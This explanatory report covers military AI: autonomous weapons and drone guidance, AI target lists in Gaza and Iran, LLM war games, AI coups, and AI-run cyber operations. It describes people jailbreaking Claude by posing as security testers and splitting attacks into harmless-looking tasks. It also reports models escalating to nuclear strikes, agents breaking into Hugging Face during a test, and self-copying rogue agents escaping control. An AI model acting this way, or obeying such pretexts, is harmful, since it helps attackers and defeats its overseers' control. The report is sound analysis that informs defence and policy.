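| Full autonomy | Software | Nothing after launch | The Israeli Harpy, which flies into radar stations |

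Only supervised and fully autonomous weapons meet the definition, and neither kind needs modern AI. Phalanx has defended ships against missiles since 1980, and Harpy homes in on radar signals.

Bullfrog, a robotic mount for a machine gun, is close to fully autonomous. It finds, identifies and tracks targets by itself, but an operator must approve firing. The US Marine Corps chose it to shoot down drones under a prototype contract worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*. The manufacturer's footage also shows it switching to targets on the ground. The company says software protections prevent Bullfrog from attacking anyone without human oversight, but a later software version could remove them without any change to the gun.

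### How a drone finishes an attack by itself

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video. A guidance module can take over for the last few hundred metres.

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target.
2. A detection model on board examines each video frame and draws boxes around objects it classifies as vehicles or people, with a confidence score for each.
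3. The pilot chooses a box. In a fully autonomous version, software would choose one by a rule, such as the highest score for "tank".
4. A tracking program finds the same object in every new frame, even if it moves or briefly disappears behind a tree.
5. The guidance program steers the drone to keep the target's direction constant. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two will collide.
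6. The explosive detonates on impact or close to the target.

Radio jamming makes the pilot's part of this much harder. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands or the drone's video. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so the strength of the jamming relative to the pilot's signal at the drone is

*J*/*S* = (*P*<sub>jammer</sub>/*P*<sub>pilot</sub>) × (*d*<sub>pilot</sub>/*d*<sub>jammer</sub>)²

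where *P* is transmitting power and *d* is the distance to the drone. Suppose both transmitters are equally powerful, the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer sits 500 metres from the drone, beside the target. The jamming is then 20², or 400, times as strong as the pilot's signal. The link is therefore weakest at the end of the attack, when the pilot needs it most. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that has already locked on to its target no longer needs the link.

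Ukraine and Russia also get around jamming with drones that send video through a thin glass fibre unrolled behind them. The fibre keeps a person in control but adds weight and can snag. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate the final approach, but it doesn't force them to let software choose the target.

The model on board the drone is tiny compared with frontier models. YOLOv8n, a widely used detection model, has about 3 million parameters, whereas Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 has about a trillion. At 30 frames a second, the drone has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. A frontier model in a distant data centre would be too slow, and the drone could reach it only over the kind of link that the enemy is jamming. Developers can use frontier AI beforehand to write the drone's software, label training pictures or plan the mission, though they could do the same work more slowly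 without it.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, collected the best-known figures on performance in a 2025 study of Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare. She reported that automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs nearly seven drones for each hit on average, and at 75% it needs fewer than two. This is good evidence that the technique works, but the figures come from people who build and use the drones, not from a controlled test. The drones with and without automatic guidance probably also had different pilots, targets and levels of jamming. Bondar found that people still decided what to attack.

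Evidence of fully autonomous attacks on people is much weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not clearly say that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. According to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, but not yet widely. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, because a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target.

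### How software builds a list of targets

Software that proposes targets uses the satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls, phone locations and informants' reports that an army collects, which are far more than people can review. One program first puts these into a common form, so that each item has a time, a place and, if possible, a name. It then links items that seem to concern the same vehicle, building or person. Another program compares the combined record with known examples and gives it a score. If the score is high, the vehicle, building or person goes on a list of proposed targets, with coordinates and the reasons for suspicion.

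An analyst checks the entry, a lawyer may assess the likely harm to civilians, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts look at new pictures to see what the weapon hit. The result goes back into the database, so an error at this stage can affect later targets.

Specialised programs usually do the image recognition and scoring. Frontier models are more useful for language tasks, such as translating calls, summarising reports, answering an officer's questions and ranking the entries. They also bring new dangers, because a language model can mistranslate a word or invent a connection and still write a fluent summary.

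Maven, the American system that ran Claude until 2026, speeds up targeting. Emelia Probasco of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. She found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting staff of roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compared an exercise with a war, so it is weak evidence of how well the smaller staff would do under fire. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven's advantage came from examining many more pictures than the soldiers did.

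The US Army is putting $700 million into AI that turns intelligence into a list of targets, according to *Армия США выделяет $700 млн на ИИ* (Antipov, 2026).

### Gaza, Venezuela and Iran

The most detailed account of such a system in war came in April 2024, when the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program used in Gaza. The officers said that it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A check of several hundred of the marked people had found that about 90% were correctly identified. After that, officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

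The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes likely to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. People, not Lavender, set that limit, and a stricter one would have led to far fewer deaths from the same list.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence, and said analysts examine each target independently. In both accounts, software combined intelligence about individuals, but they differ on what officers did with the result. The six officers had direct knowledge, and their accounts support each other. But the officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the program or the check that produced the 90% figure.

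Israel has been more open about a related program called the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier conflict, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year.

Commercial AI seems to have supported work similar to that of Lavender, an Israeli scoring program that was not itself a frontier model. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen steeply after October 2023. The military used them partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which it could then compare with the results of its own targeting systems.

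It is easier to establish that the American military uses frontier AI than what effect this has. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026, citing unnamed people, that the military had used Claude through Palantir's software in the January operation in Venezuela. The report did not show whether Claude helped to choose a target, summarised documents or did something else. The operation was a raid to capture one man, so it did not need a list of thousands of targets.

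The Iran war provides somewhat better evidence. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, which included Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Much of this account also came from unnamed sources, and it does not show how many proposals officers rejected or how many strikes would have happened without Maven. If the report is right, a military used one of the most powerful models then available to plan attacks, and people approved the strikes.

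The Brennan Center says that military AI has spread with minimal transparency. Most of what the public knows about its use in battle comes from leaks, and people who leak usually have a motive, such as guilt about the system or pride in it.

### What approval amounts to with 5,500 targets

CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites "US Strikes 5,500 Targets in Iran", a video update from Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command dated 11 March 2026. Nobody has published how many of those targets came from AI, but 5,500 is a realistic figure to use in an example.

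Suppose that software proposes 5,500 targets and 10% of them are wrong, the rate the Israeli officers gave for Lavender. The list then contains 550 mistakes. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the mistakes, the number they approve is

5,500 × 0.10 × (1 − *c*)

Nobody has measured *c* for a real army. The table assumes that *c* rises with the time spent on each target and that reviewers never reject a correct target.

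| Time per target | Total review time | Share of mistakes caught (assumed) | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 31 hours | 10% | 495 |
| 5 minutes | 458 hours | 50% | 275 |
| 30 minutes | 2,750 hours | 80% | 110 |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could review the whole list in three 11-hour shifts but would miss nine out of ten mistakes. A person would have approved every strike, as the rules require, but the review would have had little effect on which targets the army hit.

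Careful review of targets requires few people for a war on this scale. Twenty-three officers working 12 hours a day could spend half an hour on each target and finish in ten days. An army that reviews each target for 20 seconds is therefore mostly doing so by choice. The exception is a mobile target, such as a missile launcher that will drive away within minutes.

More time helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to examine. An officer who is shown the same blurred picture the program analyzed, along with a score of 93%, is likely to agree with the program. Psychologists call this automation bias. The reviewer would catch more mistakes with a new photograph or a call to someone near the site than with another ten minutes on the original file.

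"90% accurate" can mean two different things. The Israeli officers described a check of people the program had already marked, so one marked person in ten was marked wrongly. Software makers often mean that their program classifies 90% of all cases correctly, which can produce a much less accurate list. In a population of one million adults that includes 30,000 fighters, a program that is right about 90% of the fighters and 90% of everyone else would mark 27,000 fighters and 97,000 other people. Nearly four out of five people on its list would not be fighters.

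### Ten projects at the Pentagon

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and surveyed one official from each for a report dated 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it went into use. Most teams had at least begun to follow the principles. Some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not yet have decided how to monitor their systems.

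*Пентагон хочет внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские дроны* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, lists several projects from a GAO report on ten military uses of AI, probably the report mentioned earlier. Automatic target recognition was the main priority. The US Army plans to fit its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones, and the Navy is adding target recognition to unmanned boats. Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS that would let air and sea drones from different makers operate together. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents that advise battalions and smaller units when they lose contact with headquarters.

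Most of these projects involve sensors and vehicle movement, for which a small specialised model may be enough. The Marines' agents are closer to frontier AI. They also show why jamming matters for decisions as well as for drones, since a unit that is cut off can't consult senior commanders.

The office that is meant to help such teams follow the principles is understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

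The survey's ten projects are too few to represent more than 300, and it relied on officials' answers rather than tests of the weapons. Those answers are still useful because they come from the people building the systems, who had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the country than "imperfect alignment", so the empty posts may reflect his priorities as much as a problem with hiring.

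### War games with language models

A language model that advises a headquarters might also affect whether a war escalates. Researchers have tested this by having models play the leaders of countries in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack), ran each combination ten times, and scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict. All five models escalated in some runs, often abruptly, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training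 to be helpful and harmless, which a military would be unlikely to use as an adviser.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield rather than cities, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender or give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

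GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and became much more aggressive when it had a deadline. This suggests the rules of the game explain part of the result. When a player faces certain defeat on turn 15, taking a risk on turn 14 makes sense, but real crises rarely end on a fixed date.

People also use nuclear weapons in war games, where nobody dies, so the models' record means little without a human comparison. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams through an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall choices resembled the experts' quite closely but differed on particular actions, and the simulated team members argued much less than real ones. An adviser that offers no disagreement would be a poor replacement for a staff, even if its recommendations are sensible on average.

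The experiments suggest that a language model's advice in a crisis can vary a great deal with the model and with how an officer frames the question. They don't show that AI will cause a nuclear war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and no military has announced plans to let a language model make that decision. The models in these games are also several releases old.

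### Precision, easier wars and responsibility

Supporters of automated weapons argue that they can save lives on both sides. A soldier in danger has a reason to shoot first, but a robot can wait until the target is certain because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made this argument for years, adding that machines do not act from fear or revenge. A drone that recognises a tank can also replace an artillery barrage that would destroy the surrounding street. Defence also has to be fast. Bullfrog's maker claims it can shoot down a drone for as little as $10, while the missiles now used for this can cost hundreds of thousands.

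Better aim reduces harm only if the army chooses the right targets and does not respond by attacking more often. If a new system halves the civilian deaths per strike but the army carries out four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians die. The Israeli accounts suggest that this concern is realistic, since the army used software that could produce many more targets during a very intense bombing campaign. They cannot show that the software made the campaign so intense, because Israel would have fought a large war after the attacks of 7 October 2023 in any case.

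Losing fewer soldiers might also make it easier for a government to start a war, because voters often turn against a war when casualties rise. The United States used drones for years in parts of Pakistan where it was unwilling to send troops. But the same technology also helps countries such as Ukraine defend themselves with fewer losses. Lower casualties are a danger mainly where a government would attack without a good reason.

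The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because the programmer did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. One reply is that a commander who uses a weapon without knowing what it will attack is responsible for that decision, just as one who scatters mines near a village is. This reply works well for reckless use, but less well if the weapon passed its tests and then failed unexpectedly. In a targeting chain, the blame may also be divided between an analyst, a lawyer, a commander and a software company that each relied on the others.

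### Soldiers who can refuse

Hadshar and Davidson's worry that a small group could seize the state applies to armies as well as AI developers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this worry in another Forethought paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but key units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obey whoever holds the command codes would let such a coup go ahead.

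A partly automated army could make a coup possible even if most of its soldiers were still human. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as other units did not intervene.

One proposal is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, divide control of automated forces among several people, and have independent experts search the systems for hidden loyalties. Training AI to refuse orders conflicts with the Pentagon's wish for models that refuse fewer requests. A machine can't always obey its commander and also refuse illegal orders. Someone would have to decide in advance which orders are illegal and prevent the people giving orders from changing that decision.

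This argument is a forecast with no direct evidence, since no one has yet attempted a coup with autonomous weapons. Present drones can kill people and destroy vehicles, but they cannot guard a ministry, run a television station or arrest legislators. They also need large human crews to arm, repair and launch them, and those crews can also refuse. The risk would become more serious once machines could patrol streets and maintain each other, and it would depend on who can change their software, which could be a company as well as a general.

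### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this by deciding where and when to activate the weapon and what kinds of target it may attack, without having to approve each attack.

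A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it goes into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check, among other things, that realistic tests show the weapon works as intended, that it will end an attack or request instructions if it cannot stay within its limits, and that its use is lawful.

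Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need this review, and neither do supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive covers weapons, software that only proposes targets for a person to approve doesn't need the review either. A list of thousands of targets can therefore receive less high-level attention than a single new autonomous drone, though the law of war applies to both.

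Department strategy papers say that AI should support personnel and leave decisions to military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Hegseth's recent decisions give speed more priority. In September 2026 he announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 members that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open formal negotiations on binding rules.

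The conference did not agree to this. Instead, it told a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, as reported in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest.

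Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drew out the talks, and that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine depends on automatic guidance more than almost any other country. Its position may be easier to understand if the rules would still allow a drone to finish an attack on a tank that a pilot has chosen.

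Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might attract many members. It would not bind the countries with the most advanced programmes unless they joined, though it could make their weapons harder to sell. It could also commit members to keeping such weapons from armed groups and criminals. The UN human rights office warns that these groups may otherwise find the weapons increasingly easy to get.

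## AI-built malware and cyber operations

An armed group has to buy or build every autonomous weapon it uses, but anyone who obtains a piece of malware can copy it for free. The main costs of a cyber operation have been skilled people and secret knowledge about the target. So far, AI has reduced the need for skilled people much more than the need for secret knowledge.

### The stages of an operation

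In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) matched AI tools to each step of a cyberattack, using a standard model from the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The table groups those steps into five stages.

| Stage | What attackers do | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Collect information about an organisation, its staff and its computers | Reads, translates and summarises in minutes what used to take analysts days |
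| Finding a flaw | Look for weak software, or for people they can deceive | Examines far more software than a human team could |
| Gaining entry | Use the flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive email | Writes convincing messages and adapts code to the target |
| Moving through the network | Get wider permissions and look for valuable machines | Keeps track of hundreds of systems at once |
| Acting | Steal or destroy data, or interfere with equipment | Sorts stolen data by value, and increasingly plans the next step |

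AI makes an operation much easier only if it speeds up the stage that was holding the attackers back. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review from Lazar's MINT Lab, describes a 2025 study of this by Rodriguez and colleagues, who analysed more than 12,000 cases of AI use in cyberattacks and built 50 tests covering the whole attack process. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed only 16% of the tests, though it did better than expected at avoiding detection. Newer models are far more capable, so the study is now more useful for its method than for this score.

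### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet was a precise cyber weapon built before AI could help with such work. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted building it.

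The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. They had to know exactly which equipment the plant used. Its control network had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the malware inside, reportedly an engineer whom Dutch intelligence had recruited. The New York Times reported that the builders tested the malware on centrifuges of the same design as the plant's, and that President Bush approved the programme and President Obama continued it.

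Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers but did little harm to most of them, because its destructive part ran only when it found the equipment it was designed to attack. It destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced.

In June 2017, according to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It spread by itself through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine and made their data unusable. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. The malware even hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar point out that NotPetya was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt to what it found.

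| What Stuxnet needed | How much AI reduces the need |
|---|---|
| Staff | A great deal, since models can write code, test it and run many steps of an attack |
| Intelligence | Partly: models can sort stolen documents, but someone may still have to enter a closed site |
| Testing | A great deal for ordinary software, much less for rare industrial equipment |
| Authorisation | Not at all, since this is a political and legal decision |

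AI therefore helps most with attacks on ordinary office networks, where the software is familiar and the attacker doesn't need a spy. It also helps a reckless attacker more than a careful one. Stuxnet's developers spent much of their effort avoiding unwanted damage, which NotPetya's developers hardly tried to do.

### The campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation in which people used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins.

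The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as the first break-in and the final theft of data.

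Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges, the operator supplied 4% of the working time. Anthropic must therefore have based its estimate on something other than working time, but it did not explain what.

Outside specialists doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let defenders look for the same intruders or check its claims. The attackers mostly used freely available tools, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber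 defence and ended its report by urging security teams to try AI.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened, because Anthropic had little to gain from telling customers that spies had deceived its product. Whatever the correct percentage, a state's hackers used a frontier model without developing, owning or officially buying it.

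### Cheaper models in real attacks

By late 2026 other organisations were reporting similar attacks, many of them run with cheaper models. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, free software that directs several AI agents through a break-in. Its developer published it in July for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after criminals and spies began using it, but copies remain available. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

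ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. The FBI found that attackers most often chose DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models, which rarely refused requests if the user described the work as security testing. This suggests that attackers can benefit from AI in cyber operations without owning the most powerful models.

Both states and criminals appear to use the AI hacking tool ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked one campaign to a China-aligned group, and that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

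Most attempts still seem to fail. The campaign Microsoft investigated tried to enter more than 2,250 customer networks through a backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this figure counts attempts, although early accounts treated them all as victims. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 successful break-ins, or about 7%. iAfrica reports nine confirmed break-ins among more than 200 targets for another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, whereas The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. A low success rate matters less to attackers who can make thousands of attempts with little effort.

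### What the British tests found

Britain's AISI gives models a simulated company network and counts how often they take it over completely. Its first network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the model, including on Cooling Tower, a network with industrial equipment.

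| Date | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
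| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. Chance is much less likely to explain the December results, because a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

Zero Energy was also harder than the earlier networks because AISI protected it better and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

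The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' main protections did not run because it was incompatible with the simulation. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well they could get in from outside.

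Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks without human help. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

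### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber-risk rating, Critical, before these tests. A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach this level.

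Outside tests partly support the rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the American security laboratory Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. Across all difficulty levels, Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks, or 38%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But it solved none of the seven hardest tasks and never broke into a fully protected target. In a stronger result from OpenAI's own specialists, Astra went from limited access to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

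OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get round these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Someone who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close the account after the first few, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. The NCSC expects open models to reach Astra's present ability during 2027, since they are several months behind.

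Companies' own AI agents also accessed outside systems in 2026. In the most notable case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

### Agents that copy themselves

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build military cyber agents, which would plan and carry out whole operations without people. They argue that such an agent could escape its makers' control and cause a catastrophe. An uncontrolled drone eventually runs out of fuel, but a cyber agent could copy itself to computers around the world, divide its model among them, and replace any part that defenders removed.

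They expect these agents to target electricity, fuel and water supplies, because a state can coerce its opponents by threatening these supplies. A small country might want a "dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. They think competition would push states to use the agents before testing them properly.

Recent results make the technical part of this argument more convincing than it was in 2025. At that time, Dubber and Lazar had no public evidence that such an agent existed, and they thought existing AI was weakest at planning a whole operation. Astra's runs in Zero Energy suggest that models can now plan a complete attack, at least when nobody is actively defending the target.

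The argument about motive is less certain. Russia cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2024 American agencies said Chinese hackers had hidden in the networks of American infrastructure companies. But hackers who want to keep their access secret for years have good reason to avoid a self-spreading agent that might expose them.

A cyber dead hand is also a poor deterrent. Dubber and Lazar themselves observe that revealing a flaw makes it useless, since the owner can repair it. An enemy might not believe a threat without proof, but to prove the threat was real, a government would have to reveal some of what made it work.

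Military researchers have proposed autonomous agents for defence. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) argued that NATO needed mobile agents that would hide in its own networks and destroy enemy malware when no specialist was available. These agents would need some of the same abilities as attacking agents, but their owners could at least switch off the network they were on.

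The hardest step for a rogue agent may be finding enough hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. Most of the vulnerable devices on the internet are routers, cameras and ordinary computers that could not run it. A model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, needs only 16 gigabytes and would fit on a good gaming computer, but it would be less capable.

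Dividing a large model among many machines makes it slow. If each new token passes through 20 machines, with a 50-millisecond delay at each, the model produces one token a second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Even if the model had to write only a tenth of those in sequence, the same work would take 85 days instead of 15 hours. Running several copies at once would shorten this, and Dubber and Lazar regard the delay as an engineering problem that a rich state could reduce within a few years.

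An agent could avoid the hardware problem by stealing access to someone else's model. Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that customers use to pay for AI services. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for more searches, which Amazon called a "self-sustaining operation". But the AI companies can cancel such keys, so an agent that relies on them is easier to stop than one with its own copy of the weights.

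Dubber and Lazar are probably right that defenders might never remove every copy. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers years later. Dubber and Lazar also note that attackers have copied hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time, so defenders may not notice a model being copied, despite its size.

Defenders can still keep the electricity on without cleaning every computer in the world. They can separate power stations from office networks and train staff to run equipment by hand, as Dubber and Lazar recommend. An agent would also have to understand many different industrial systems to damage them all, and Stuxnet's builders needed months of work for one. The argument is a strong case for a persistent and expensive threat, but a catastrophe would also require many infrastructure companies to have neglected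 basic precautions, which is plausible.

### Who may order an attack

In the United States, the president can order a military cyberattack as commander-in-chief and can delegate much of that power. Under Obama, operations likely to have serious consequences needed his personal approval. In 2018 Trump issued a secret directive, NSPM-13, which let the defense secretary approve many operations without asking him each time. Congress confirmed the same year that the military may operate secretly in cyberspace. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive operation.

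US Cyber Command carries out most US military cyber operations. The CIA works under separate rules, which require a written presidential finding for covert action and notice to the congressional intelligence committees.

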